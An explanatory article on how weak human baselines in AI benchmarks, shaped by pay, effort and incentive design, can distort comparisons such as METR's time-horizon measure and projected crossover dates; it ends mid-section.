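# Weak human baselines in AI evaluation: pay, effort and projected crossover dates

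## What a human baseline is and what depends on it

Researchers measure what an AI system can do by giving it a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A score of 60% could be poor or impressive depending on how hard the tasks are, so evaluators often give the same tasks to people. A *human baseline* is the measured performance of a defined group of people on those tasks. A *baseliner* is a person who attempts the tasks so that evaluators can compute that baseline.

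Claims that AI has matched or overtaken people at some skill usually rest on a comparison with a human baseline. Most baseliners do paid work for a stranger. Their tasks take anywhere from seconds to a full working day, and how hard they try depends partly on what they gain by it. A *weak baseline* is a human baseline below what the same kind of people would achieve with good reason to try and fair conditions. An AI system can pass a weak baseline without being better at the work than those people.

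### One score beside another

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, gives an example with invented numbers. A fictional model, Apex 2.7, averages 47.3% on a test, while a fictional comparison group of 15 scientists with doctorates in relevant fields averages 62%. The model therefore scores about 15 points below these experts, which a reader could not tell from its score alone.

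The example includes a second result for the same model. Apex 2.7 scores 63.7%, slightly above the experts, when evaluators give it better supporting software and a larger resource limit, and count the best of five answers. This effort to get the best performance out of a test-taker is called *elicitation*.

People need elicitation too. The fictional experts earn $200 an hour plus bonuses for high scores, and they have eight hours and internet access. If they had instead received a small flat fee, hurried through the test and averaged 45%, the model's ordinary 47.3% would have counted as better than expert, even though the experts knew just as much.

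### What people did and what they could have done

A baseline records what baseliners did on one occasion. Nobody can observe what they could have done on that occasion with better pay or more time. Solving a task shows that a person can solve it, but failing is weaker evidence that they can't, because the score is the same whether they lacked the knowledge, misread the instructions, or decided after three hours that the fee did not justify a fourth.

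The same gap exists for AI systems, but evaluators can narrow it more easily because they can run a model on the same task many times, starting it fresh each time and changing the prompt or tools between runs. A person who has spent a day on a problem cannot come to it fresh again. The nearest substitute is to give the task to similar people under better conditions and see how much higher they score. This only raises the lower bound on what people can score, because the second group may also have been able to do better.

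### METR and the 50% time horizon

Much of the public argument about when AI will overtake people draws on data from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit of about 30 people in Berkeley, California, whose staff split off from another AI safety nonprofit in 2023. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, private philanthropies provide most of METR's funding, and the major AI companies give it free computing credits but no money. The article also says AI researchers and Wall Street investors study one METR chart for signs that progress is speeding up or slowing down.

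That chart plots the *50% time horizon* of successive AI models. METR pays skilled people to attempt tasks, mostly in software, and times those who succeed. It then runs an AI system on the same tasks and estimates how long a task would take a person if the system had a 50% chance of completing it. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are. The AI typically finishes them several times faster than a person.

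Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They estimated a horizon of two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, from 2025, with the horizon doubling about every seven months in between. By February 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, though Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR warns on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) again said that capabilities were getting harder to measure, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

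The shortage of measured human times is part of the difficulty. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January, the suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or longer. METR had measured human times for only 5 of them and relied on estimates for the rest.

In the original study, Kwa and colleagues collected 558 human attempts at the longer tasks, of which 286 succeeded and 272 failed. METR paid extra for speed or success, and a baseliner could fail by giving up, submitting a wrong answer or running out of time. The 51% success rate alone therefore does not distinguish people who could not do a task from people who stopped trying.

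### Which humans

The term "human level" is meaningful only if we specify which humans it refers to. A baseline's *reference group* is the people whose performance it represents, and the groups now in use differ enormously.

Crowd workers, hired through online platforms, make large samples practical. *GAIN* (2026), a benchmark of how language models make decisions when rules fit a goal imperfectly, used seven workers for each of 1,200 scenarios, for a total of 8,400 decisions. The workers were at least 23 years old, had work experience, and read the same instructions as the models. The researchers also included dummy scenarios that told workers which answer to pick, to catch anyone who was not reading. This check removes inattentive workers but cannot distinguish a careful worker from one who reads each scenario once and clicks. *M3-BENCH* (2026), which tests social behaviour in games where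 players' interests partly conflict, planned for 50 people from a Chinese crowdsourcing platform. Its protocol describes the lack of a performance bonus as a limitation.

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose using a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education as the human baseline. They would place each AI system on the distribution of human scores, which could show that a system is above the median at reasoning but below it at social cognition.

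METR's baseliners are skilled people who are new to the particular task. They work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, have about five years of relevant experience on average, and mostly attended universities in the world's top 100. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the sample is far too small and drawn from METR's own peers. The complaint about size is fair for the longest tasks, which have few measured times. But a tilt towards graduates of leading universities is more likely to raise the baseline above the average programmer's level than to lower it.

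Familiarity with the work can matter more than general skill. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors a small set of real issues from METR's own code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the code's maintainers did. AI agents did about as well as predicted from the contractors' times, but worse than predicted from the maintainers' times. The same agents could therefore look close to human level or far from it, depending on which group was used as the baseline.

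Domain experts set a higher bar. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems choose and design experiments, recruited 24 researchers with experience directly related to their tasks and paid each of them to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two experts attempted every task, and the best attempt is the baseline, which moves the comparison from the typical expert towards the top performer. Top performance is hard to measure because a maximum depends on one person and tends to rise as more people take part. Partly for this reason, Burnell and colleagues prefer the 99th percentile to the sample maximum, and add that no practical sample is likely to capture the full scope of human capabilities.

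A reference group can be a team, whose members can divide a long task or pool their judgments into one answer, so an AI system that beats each member separately may still lose to the team. An organisation can also use its own staff as the standard. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that rank highest on Epoch's own index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

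### Who relies on the comparison

AI developers use human baselines to describe what their systems can do, and their strongest claim is that a system is "superhuman". In *Position*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) check 115 human baselines and argue that the usual methods are not rigorous or well documented enough to support such claims. McCaslin and colleagues object that some developers' published test reports describe a model as above the human average without defining the level of expertise behind that average. They add that even "expert" can refer to people whose knowledge has little to do with the threat in question.

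Developers also use human working time as a unit of task length. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks of two to four human hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The human hours are estimates, so no baseliner's effort directly affects the figures, but what the figures mean still depends on whose hours the estimators had in mind.

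When evaluators test for dangerous capabilities, comparing a model with humans can inform decisions about safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI both treat an AI system able to automate a junior AI researcher's work as high risk. Both companies also watch for systems that would help a malicious novice develop biological or chemical weapons. In these cases, the threat determines the right reference group. A model that scores below specialists with doctorates could still greatly help someone with no training, so a comparison with experts alone might give false reassurance.

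Forecasters use human data to predict when AI will reach a given level of ability. Kwa and colleagues extended their trend and projected that AI would reach a time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. They warned that the trend might change and that their tasks might not represent real work.

### Which way the error runs

A human score that is too low makes the AI system compared with it look stronger than it is. McCaslin and colleagues warn that in safety testing, poor elicitation of the human sample can produce an artificially low baseline, which may lead evaluators to overstate the risk from the model. A developer might restrict a useful system unnecessarily, or announce a superhuman result that would not have held up against a better-motivated group.

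How much a weak baseline matters depends on the gap between the model's score and the human score. If a model answers 95% of questions correctly and experts answer 50%, no plausible bonus would raise the experts' score enough to close the gap. McCaslin and colleagues accept that evaluators may leave out a human baseline where weaker models already score far above experts. Weak baselines mislead when the two scores are close, which is also when people argue about whether AI has matched human performance.

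Weak baselines can bias time-based measures in either direction. If baseliners work slowly, tasks appear longer than they are and the AI's time horizon comes out too long, which again favours the AI. Giving up can have the opposite effect, because METR calculates a task's length from successful attempts only, and those may come from the faster workers. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%, so METR's standard figure may understate what AI can do in this respect. The same reanalysis found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

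Low effort most clearly affects forecasts that compare AI directly with human success rates. A *crossover date* is the date at which a fitted trend of AI performance reaches the human baseline. If low effort makes the baseline too low, a rising trend reaches it too early. METR's projection for month-long tasks marks when AI reaches a chosen task length. It involves no human success rate, so it is not a crossover date in this sense.

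The forum post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses METR's human data to compare AI systems directly with the baseliners. It computes a *human-relative time horizon*, the task length up to which an AI system succeeds more often than the baseliners. That horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for METR's 50% measure over the same period. The post concludes that AI would reach human level in roughly 2026–2027, with substantial uncertainty. The calculation counts baseliners who gave up as having failed. If many of them could have finished with better reason to continue, the true human success rate is higher, and AI would reach human level later than the post projects.

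## How pay and stakes change effort and scores

A capable person may have good reason to give up on a hard problem. The *opportunity cost* of spending another hour on it is what they could earn from other work in that time. If the problem is unlikely to pay as much, stopping makes sense, but the evaluator still records a failure.

### Continue, guess or quit

Someone partway through a task can continue, submit a guess or quit. If the only reward is a bonus for success, the value of continuing is:

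expected pay per hour = chance of success × bonus ÷ further hours needed

In an invented example, a baseliner is stuck on a hard programming problem. She thinks four more hours would give her a 30% chance of solving it, and the bonus for success is $200. Continuing is worth $60 on average, or $15 an hour. She could instead start a fresh one-hour task with a 70% chance of a $50 bonus, which is worth $35 an hour. If she cares only about money, she quits the first task.

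The hours she has already spent make no difference, because she cannot get them back. To keep her, the evaluator would have to raise the bonus to about $467. But with the same skill, she would stay for the original $200 if there were no fresh task and her next best option paid $12 an hour.

The option to guess makes continuing even less attractive. Suppose there is no penalty for wrong answers and an immediate guess has a 5% chance of being right. Four more hours of work then raise her chance of success by only 25 percentage points, which is worth $50, or $12.50 an hour.

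People may also stay because they find the problem interesting or take pride in solving it, or leave because they are bored. The baseliner in the example would continue if she valued the work itself at an extra $20 an hour. *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) describes studies in which people repeatedly bet on which of two lights would come on. Always betting on the more frequent light earns the most, but people kept switching between the two. They switched less when researchers raised the stakes, which suggests that they had been giving up a little money to relieve the boredom.

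This kind of arithmetic can predict behaviour well. *Combining "Real Effort" with Induced Effort Costs* (2015) introduced a computer ball-catching task that lets researchers control how much each bit of effort costs the participant. When people earned a fixed amount per catch, their effort closely matched the predictions. Baseliners face a harder decision because they have to estimate both their chance of success and the time they still need. Someone who underestimates their ability will quit too early.

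If ten people as able as the baseliner in the example all quit at the same point, none of them would solve a task that about three could have solved. This problem affects long tasks most. If the bonus is the same for a one-hour task and an eight-hour task, the bonus per hour is an eighth as large on the longer one.

### Five ways to pay

An *incentive scheme* is the rule for calculating a participant's pay from their time and results. The table below applies five schemes to the same baseliner, who has worked five hours and has a 30% chance of success if she works four more. The amounts are invented.

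| Scheme | What four more hours add to her pay | Behaviour it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee of $100 per attempt | Nothing | Finishing or giving up early |
| Hourly rate of $40 | $160, whether or not she succeeds | Staying on, with no reason to hurry |
| Success bonus of $200 | $60 on average | Choosing tasks that look quick and likely to succeed |
| Speed bonus of $200 for a solution within six hours | Nothing, since she would miss the limit | Working fast, and dropping a task once the limit is out of reach |
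| Prize of $2,000 for the best of 20 people | Depends on her chance of coming first | Great effort from likely winners and little from everyone else |

With a flat fee, participants earn more per hour the faster they finish. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) paid online workers $5 for a set of questions that took about 25 minutes, or roughly $12 an hour. A worker who rushed through in 15 minutes would have made $20 an hour from that base payment.

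An hourly rate removes this reason to rush and pays people even if they fail. But it gives them no financial reason to succeed unless they expect good results to bring them more work. A success bonus gives them that reason, but they then bear the risk of failing. Someone who dislikes uncertain income may quit even when the average pay is slightly better than the alternative. Speed bonuses are useful when evaluators want to know how quickly a person can work, but they also encourage people to check their work less carefully. METR combined payments for success and speed in its software baselines, and the next section examines the consequences.

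A large prize can draw extraordinary effort from people who expect to be near the top, but it can also lead them to gamble, because second place may pay no more than last. Camerer and Hogarth note that experimental economists tend to avoid such contests for this reason, although few researchers had checked whether the predicted gambling happens.

Laboratory comparisons have found less difference between schemes than the table suggests. Camerer and Hogarth describe an earlier review by Bonner, Young and Hastie that found little systematic difference among flat rates, payment per item, payment per item with an element of chance, quotas and contests. But laboratory sessions usually last one to three hours and rarely give participants the option of leaving for better-paid work. They measure how hard people try during the session, and are much weaker evidence of whether someone would abandon a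 long task for another one.

### Where effort limits the score

Camerer and Hogarth reviewed 74 experiments that compared people working for no, low or high performance pay. The most common result was no change in average performance. They counted results instead of pooling the data, so some of the findings of no change may come from studies too small to detect a real effect. Among the exceptions, pay helped most on *effort-limited* tasks, where people can do better simply by trying harder with what they already know.

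In an experiment by Libby and Lipe, performance pay improved recall more than recognition. People studied a list of 28 accounting controls. Some received a flat $2, while others earned 10 cents for each item they remembered, with an extra $5 for the top five performers. The second group worked about three minutes longer and recalled 12.0 items, compared with 9.8 for the first. When the task was to recognise the same items on a new list, scores rose only from 15.8 to 16.3. Recall takes persistence, whereas people tend to recognise an item quickly or not at all.

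Pay also affects performance on dull, repetitive work. Bonner and colleagues found that it often improved performance on clerical tasks and on vigilance tasks such as spotting typing errors, but almost never on problem-solving. A review by Jenkins and colleagues found that pay usually raised the amount of work people produced. Only six of its 47 studies measured quality, and those found weak effects. Most AI benchmarks score whether an answer is right, so the evidence on quality is more relevant to them.

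More recent work finds a moderate average effect on output. Macera (2025), in *The roles of selection and practice in mitigating negative responses*, cites a review of 17 laboratory and field studies in which performance pay raised output by an average of 0.36 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's results are spread. If results follow a bell curve, a gain of this size would lift a middling performer above about 64% of people without performance pay.

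The gains on school tests are smaller. *Cognitive Biases* (Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, 2023) summarises research on paying students for their scores and reports mixed or small positive results. Where pay helped, scores rose by about 0.10 to 0.15 standard deviations, enough to move a median student up four to six percentiles. Payment could do little to change what these students had or had not learned during the school year.

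Whether people are paid for performance seems to matter more than how much they are paid. Camerer and Hogarth found that moving from nothing to a small amount changed behaviour more often than moving from a small amount to a larger one. *The Importance of Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation for Measuring IQ* (2013) reports a similar result from a laboratory experiment that measured how long people spent on each question of an IQ test. People spent longer, and did better as a result, when they liked the question or when a correct answer earned them money. Whether there was a payment appeared to matter more than its size.

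### Small payments and people who barely try

Performance pay often makes scores less spread out, even when it leaves the average unchanged. Camerer and Hogarth suggest that it reduces the number of extreme results, which probably come from people who are not thinking about the task. A few such people can lower a human baseline substantially.

To test how pay affects scores, Gneezy and Rustichini (1998), in *Pay Enough*, gave 160 students at the University of Haifa 45 minutes to answer 50 questions from a university admissions test, mostly on reasoning and calculation. They chose questions on which success would depend mainly on effort. Every student received 60 shekels, about $17, for turning up, and each of four groups of 40 earned a different amount per correct answer.

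| Pay per correct answer | Average score out of 50 | People scoring below 16 | Average score of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.4 | 6 | 33.1 |
| 0.1 shekels (about 3 cents) | 23.1 | 11 | 30.7 |
| 1 shekel (about 29 cents) | 34.7 | 0 | 34.7 |
| 3 shekels (about 86 cents) | 34.1 | 0 | 34.1 |

Paying students one shekel per answer raised their average score by 6.3 points compared with no performance pay. About three-quarters of that gap came from the six people in the group without performance pay who scored below 16, four of whom scored zero. Among everyone else, the difference was only 1.6 points, which could easily be chance. Gneezy and Rustichini chose the cut-off of 16 after seeing that nobody in the two best-paid groups had scored lower, so it is only a rough way to identify people who were not trying. Still, most students seem to have worked fairly hard without a bonus,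 while a minority hardly worked at all.

Tripling the payment to 3 shekels brought no further gain. Once everyone was trying, more money had little left to change.

The students who earned 0.1 shekels per answer did worse than those who earned nothing. Gneezy and Rustichini saw the same pattern among pairs of teenagers collecting for charity door to door. Pairs working for free collected 239 shekels on average, those on a 1% commission 154, and those on a 10% commission 219. In both experiments the drop from no pay to tiny pay is only weakly significant, since chance alone would produce a difference that large almost one time in ten.

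One explanation is that people infer from how they are paid what kind of arrangement they are in. In Dessi and Rustichini's (2011) summary, a student who receives only a fixed fee may feel that it already covers the work and that they owe a proper effort in return. A student offered 3 cents an answer is more likely to consider whether 3 cents is worth the effort, and many will decide that it isn't.

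People who set the pay may not expect a small payment to lower scores. Gneezy and Rustichini asked 53 other students to act as employers, who would earn 1 shekel for each correct answer a test-taker gave. They could offer the test-taker 0.1 shekels of it or nothing. Of the 53, 46 chose to pay, which cost them money and probably lowered the score.

Scores also varied widely among students who received the same pay. In the best-paid group, they ranged from 16 to 50. In a reanalysis quoted by Decision Science News, the median scores of any two pay levels differed by at most 13 answers. The top and bottom quarters of students within a single pay level were also 13 answers apart. Choosing different people could therefore change a baseline as much as changing the payment.

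### Where knowledge limits the score

A task is *knowledge-limited* if people fail because they lack the facts or methods it requires. Paying them more may make them try harder without making them more likely to succeed.

Enke and colleagues tested this with unusually large payments. They recruited 1,236 university students in Nairobi and gave them problems that people often get wrong. One problem concerned a disease that affects 1% of women. A test detects 80% of cases but gives a positive result for 9.6% of healthy women. Participants estimated how likely a woman with a positive result was to have the disease. The answer is about 8%, but most people give a much higher figure because they don't take enough account of how rare the disease is.

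Each student first worked on one type of problem without performance pay. The researchers then randomly assigned each student a maximum bonus of $1.30 or $130 for work on a different type. The larger sum was more than the typical participant's monthly income.

The students spent about 40% longer on the problems when offered the large bonus, but their scores hardly changed. In five of the six tasks, the researchers found no statistically significant difference in scores between the small bonus and the large one. Scores rose by about 0.20 standard deviations on the sixth, a set of short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. Slowing down helps with these puzzles because people can often see the mistake once they look for it. On the other tasks, extra time did little for people who did not know how to approach the problem. Even with a month's income at stake, between 40% and 90% of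 answers were wrong, depending on the task.

Experts had expected pay to improve performance much more than it did. Enke and colleagues asked 68 people, a mix of professional experimental economists and Harvard students with training in the field, to predict the results. On average they expected a 25% improvement from introducing the small bonus and another 25% from raising it a hundredfold.

Camerer and Hogarth explain such results by comparing thinking to factory production, with effort as the labour and know-how as the capital. Extra effort achieves little if a person lacks the know-how or the task is already easy. In one study, people repeated strings of digits after adding 0 or 1 to each. Higher pay made their pupils widen, a sign of mental effort, but they were already getting 88% right and did not improve.

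Skill can also determine whose performance improves with pay. In an accounting experiment by Awasthi and Pratt, a bonus of about $2.40 per correct answer reduced the share of people making errors only from 46% to 41%. Among participants who scored highest on a test of perceptual ability, the share fell from 44% to 21%, while the others did not improve. If the same holds for AI benchmarks, poor pay would lower the scores of skilled baseliners the most, because they have the most unused ability.

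Whether effort can make up for missing knowledge also depends on how much time people have. Nobody can learn probability theory in a few minutes, however much they stand to gain. A programmer who persists at a task for eight hours with internet access can learn what it requires by reading documentation and trying things. Camerer and Hogarth similarly note that the short experiments they reviewed hold know-how almost fixed and may therefore understate what incentives achieve in ordinary working life. The small effects in Nairobi are a good guide to short reasoning questions but a poor one to tasks that take a day.

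### When higher pay lowers scores

Trying harder sometimes makes people perform worse. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen asked people to predict from students' grades which of them had won honours, and gave them a formula that was 70% accurate. Those with no bonus mostly followed the formula and got 66% right. Those who earned 10 cents per correct prediction tended to rely on their own judgment and got 63%. Camerer and Hogarth also cite two studies of puzzles that require an unorthodox idea, in which people with a bonus took longer to find it. They may have been working so hard at the obvious approach that they overlooked the alternative.

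Very high stakes can also make people perform worse. In *Large Stakes and Big Mistakes* (2005), Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues asked 87 residents of a rural Indian town to play six games that tested memory, creativity and physical skill. A very good performance in a game earned 4, 40 or 400 rupees, depending on the player's group. The top amount was close to a month's average spending per person in rural India. Players reached the "very good" standard in 25.6% of games when it earned 4 rupees, 22.2% when it earned 40 and 6.3% when it earned 400.

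Ariely and colleagues then tested 24 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who could earn up to $30 or up to $300 per task. With more money at stake, the students were faster at alternating between two keys but worse at finding pairs of numbers that add up to ten. Pressure from an audience also lowered scores in a third experiment, where students at the University of Chicago solved an average of 1.16 out of three anagrams in private and 0.67 with the rest of the group watching.

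Macera repeated the adding task with 293 students in Chile and found a weaker effect. Among students who had signed up without knowing what the study involved, the number of correct answers fell by 6% when pay rose tenfold, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Fewer than one in six of these students reached the ten correct answers needed to earn anything from the task, so the size of the reward may have mattered little to the rest.

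The effect reversed among students who had answered an advertisement asking whether they were fast at adding numbers. They solved 12% more problems at the higher pay. Students who had the chance to practise for up to 20 minutes solved 9% more. The first group chose to join, so it may have differed from the others in ways besides skill, but the chance to practise was assigned at random.

For most human baselines, choking is a smaller worry than lack of effort. Evaluators usually hire people for skills they already use regularly, so they are more like Macera's volunteers than like villagers playing unfamiliar games. The payments are also far smaller relative to income. To match the top payment in India, an evaluator would have to offer a professional programmer thousands of dollars for a single task. Individuals still differ in how they respond to stakes. Macera cites a study in which about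 a quarter of people who retook a graduate admissions test with nothing at stake beat their score from the real exam.

### Pay in comparisons with AI

Few AI researchers have compared how people score when they are paid differently. Chang and colleagues did so while preparing *ChatBench*, a dataset for comparing people working alone, AI models working alone, and people working with a chatbot. Its questions come from a widely used multiple-choice benchmark.

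Chang and colleagues ran two pilots. In the first, 100 online workers received a flat $5 for completing the task. In the second, 60 workers received the same $5 plus a bonus of 10 cents per correct answer, up to $1.30. The researchers compared accuracy in the two pilots on mathematics questions, across 27 combinations of three difficulty levels, three AI models and three ways of answering (alone or in one of two arrangements with the chatbot). Accuracy was higher with the bonus in 19 of the 27, but the overall gain was only 3 percentage points.

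These 27 comparisons are weak evidence about human baselines. The pilots ran separately, without random assignment, so the two groups of workers may have differed in ability. The comparisons are not independent, because the same workers contributed to several of them. In 18 of them, people also had help from an AI model, which reduces how much their own effort could affect their scores.

The bonus was also small. If an extra minute of thought raised a worker's chance of answering correctly by 20 percentage points, it would earn them 2 cents on average, or $1.20 an hour, a tenth of what the task already pays. The pilots are therefore weak evidence of what a large bonus would do.

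Paying for correct answers also gives people a reason to cheat, such as by asking another chatbot, which would raise the score without measuring human ability. Chang and colleagues told workers not to use outside tools and looked for implausibly large gains in the second pilot. They found none and kept the bonus for their full study of 650 people.

On college mathematics in that study, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 73% of questions correctly when it could respond freely, while the workers assigned to use it answered 28% correctly on their own. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 41%, and the workers assigned to it scored 40% on their own, so a gain of 3 points would put them ahead of the model. But the two groups of workers differed by 12 points, even though both answered questions from the same pool without help. With samples of this size, chance can change a human baseline by more than the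 bonus appeared to change it.

A bonus can also reward honest reports of confidence rather than correct answers. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) paid 588 online workers $2 each to answer ten yes-or-no questions and state their confidence in every answer. Workers could also earn a bonus based on one randomly chosen question, which the researchers designed so that people would do best by reporting their confidence honestly.

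Under the scheme's rules, an honest participant who has a probability *p* of being right wins the bonus with probability (1 + *p*²) ÷ 2. Someone who answers by flipping a coin and says so has *p* = 0.5 and wins 62.5% of the time. Working on a question until they are 80% likely to be right raises this to 82%. Only one question in ten counts, so the extra work on any one question adds about 2% of the bonus to their expected pay. The scheme is a good way to learn how sure people are, but it gives them little reason to think harder.

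The workers answered 66% of the questions correctly, which Sun and colleagues describe as on a par with GPT-4o's 68%. If stronger incentives raised the workers' accuracy by the 3 points seen in the ChatBench pilots, they would score 69%, slightly ahead of GPT-4o but still 12 points behind OpenAI's o1, which scored 81%.

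## METR's software baselines: a pay scheme that made quitting worthwhile

METR's baseliners could leave for a better-paid task, which people in laboratory experiments on pay can rarely do. METR hired them to find out how long software tasks take, and its pay scheme was reasonable for collecting completion times but poor for measuring how often skilled people can succeed. Others have since used the data to measure that.

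### How METR collected its human data

Kwa and colleagues combined three sets of tasks.

| Task set | Tasks | Human time | Who attempted them | What METR took from the attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (software atomic actions) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | METR employees | Times of correct answers |
| HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Paid contractors | Times of successful attempts |
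| RE-Bench (machine learning research engineering) | 7 | 8 hours | Paid contractors | Average score, used as the pass mark for AI |

Employees got 236 of 249 attempts right on the very short tasks, so the questions about effort concern the other two sets.

On HCAST, contractors worked in the same computer environment as the AI agents. METR recorded their screens and audio to check for cheating. They could use the internet but not language models, and could pause the timer for breaks. METR asked them to finish as quickly as possible and paid them for up to eight hours per task, so most people could not complete the longest tasks.

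RE-Bench used the same pool of contractors and the same incentives, but different instructions. Contractors had a fixed eight hours to get the highest score possible, and they could use AI tools. METR set the pass mark at the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

METR staff also watched recordings of 50 attempts to see how people spent their time. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Contractors spent more than a quarter of their time looking up things they had half forgotten. The measured times therefore include some work that has little to do with the difficulty of the problem.

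### What the contractors earned

A job advert, METR's *Contractor Software Engineers*, offers $100 an hour, with more for very skilled people. Applicants needed no formal credentials, but they had to do well on a paid sample task lasting up to eight hours. The advert also offers two bonuses, both of which grow with the average time baseliners take to finish the task:

success bonus = $50 × average hours to finish

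speed bonus = $100 × average hours to finish, for the fastest successful person only

On a task that takes four hours on average, each person who succeeds earns $200, and the fastest of them earns another $400. If the task has a continuous score, the $400 goes to the highest scorer. If nobody succeeds, everyone who tried splits the $400 equally.

METR's bonuses grow with the length of the task, which avoids one problem with flat bonuses, that they pay less per hour on longer tasks. Someone who finishes in the average time earns an extra $50 an hour whether the task takes one hour or eight. But someone who needs twice the average time earns only an extra $25 an hour and has almost certainly lost the speed bonus too, so it is people who are behind who are tempted to quit.

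The earlier invented example, in which a stuck programmer could drop a hard task for a new one-hour task, used the same success bonuses. The table adds METR's hourly rate and assumes she has a 25% chance of being the fastest on the new task.

| Expected pay per hour | Stay on the first task | Switch to a fresh task |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly rate | $100 | $100 |
| Success bonus | $15 | $35 |
| Speed bonus | $0 | $25 |
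| Total | $115 | $160 |

The hourly rate is generous, but she earns it on either task, so it gives her no reason to stay on this one. Her opportunity cost is high because METR offers her something better to do. If METR had no other task for her, she would lose $115 an hour by quitting and would probably carry on until the eight hours ran out.

These rates probably did not apply to every attempt in the 2025 paper. METR said in the advert that it had recently raised the pay, so people who took part earlier presumably earned less. The advert is undated, but in it METR mentions o1-preview, a model from September 2024, and asks for 16 hours of work before the end of January.

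### 558 attempts or 460

The paper's total of 558 attempts, 286 of them successful, covers HCAST and RE-Bench together. But an appendix lists the same number of successes for HCAST alone, out of about 460 attempts.

The two counts are consistent if none of the successes came from RE-Bench, which is plausible because people on RE-Bench were maximising a score rather than trying to reach a target. The remaining 98 or so attempts would then be from RE-Bench, and it would be a mistake to count them as failures.

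On HCAST alone, the success rate is 62%, compared with 51% for the combined figures. Even 62% may be too low. The appendix's total of 460 attempts appears to include some that METR discarded for reasons other than failure, such as the use of forbidden AI tools, so the 174 attempts that METR left out are probably not all real failures.

### Why METR set the failures aside

METR defined the length of a task as the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* times. One very slow person affects a geometric mean less than it affects an ordinary average. This suits completion times because a few people take several times as long as the rest.

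Kwa and colleagues give two reasons for using only successful attempts. The first is that estimating how the chance of success on each task rises with time would take far more attempts than they could collect. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, put the typical number of attempts at about four per task. With four attempts, the measured success rate can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%.

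Second, many people failed for reasons that do not apply to an AI system. Some lacked the expertise for the particular task. Others gave up for unclear reasons, perhaps boredom or an interruption. Kwa and colleagues add that their pay scheme, which they had designed to produce successful attempts, encouraged contractors to "make a quick guess or give up early" and move on to tasks where they could expect to earn more.

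The pay scheme worked well for collecting completion times. If a contractor is unlikely to finish, another four hours will probably cost METR $400 and yield no completion time. The same money could buy several successful attempts at shorter tasks. To measure success rates, METR would have had to pay people to continue when their prospects were poor, because those attempts show whether persistence helps.

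METR researcher David Rein, interviewed in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, accepts that when someone with reasonable expertise fails a task, it is probably harder than the times from successful attempts suggest. But he also says METR wants to separate the length of a task from the knowledge it requires. On that view, METR deliberately leaves out people who lacked the knowledge, but leaving out people who had it and needed more time is harder to defend.

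### A human horizon of 1.5 hours

METR can treat its contractors as if they were an AI system and calculate their 50% time horizon in the same way. The method assumes that success becomes less likely as tasks get longer, along a curve that can be written as:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ horizon)^slope)

When the task length equals the horizon, the chance of success is 50%. The slope determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. With a slope of 1, chosen only for illustration, a group with an eight-hour horizon would complete 89% of one-hour tasks and 50% of eight-hour tasks. A group with a 1.5-hour horizon would complete 60% of the one-hour tasks and 16% of the eight-hour tasks.

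Kwa and colleagues paid people for up to eight hours per task, so they expected a human time horizon of about eight hours. They measured about 1.5 hours, which they call artificially low because many of the failures seemed to result from the incentive scheme. Taken at face value, the 1.5-hour figure would have put the best models ahead of people within seven months, and o3's horizon of 110 minutes, reported in the same paper, already exceeds it.

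The expected figure of eight hours also does not measure human ability, because it assumes that everyone could finish every task given enough time. If an eight-hour task is one that half of people finish within eight hours, then a group with an eight-hour limit should succeed half the time. But some contractors did not know enough to finish, and better pay would not have changed that within a day. With good reason to persist, the same people would probably have a horizon somewhere between the two numbers. The data cannot place it more exactly, because Kwa and colleagues say only that "a substantial fraction" of the failures would not apply to AI.

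Part of the shortfall may also come from how METR measures task length. Suppose a task usually takes 20 hours, so most people run out of time and fail, but two fast workers finish it in six. METR would record it as a six-hour task with a low success rate, and the human curve would understate how well people do on six-hour tasks.

### How one decision to quit causes two errors

When human baseliners quit early, the same attempts can make a direct comparison of success rates overstate AI's ability and METR's usual measure understate it.

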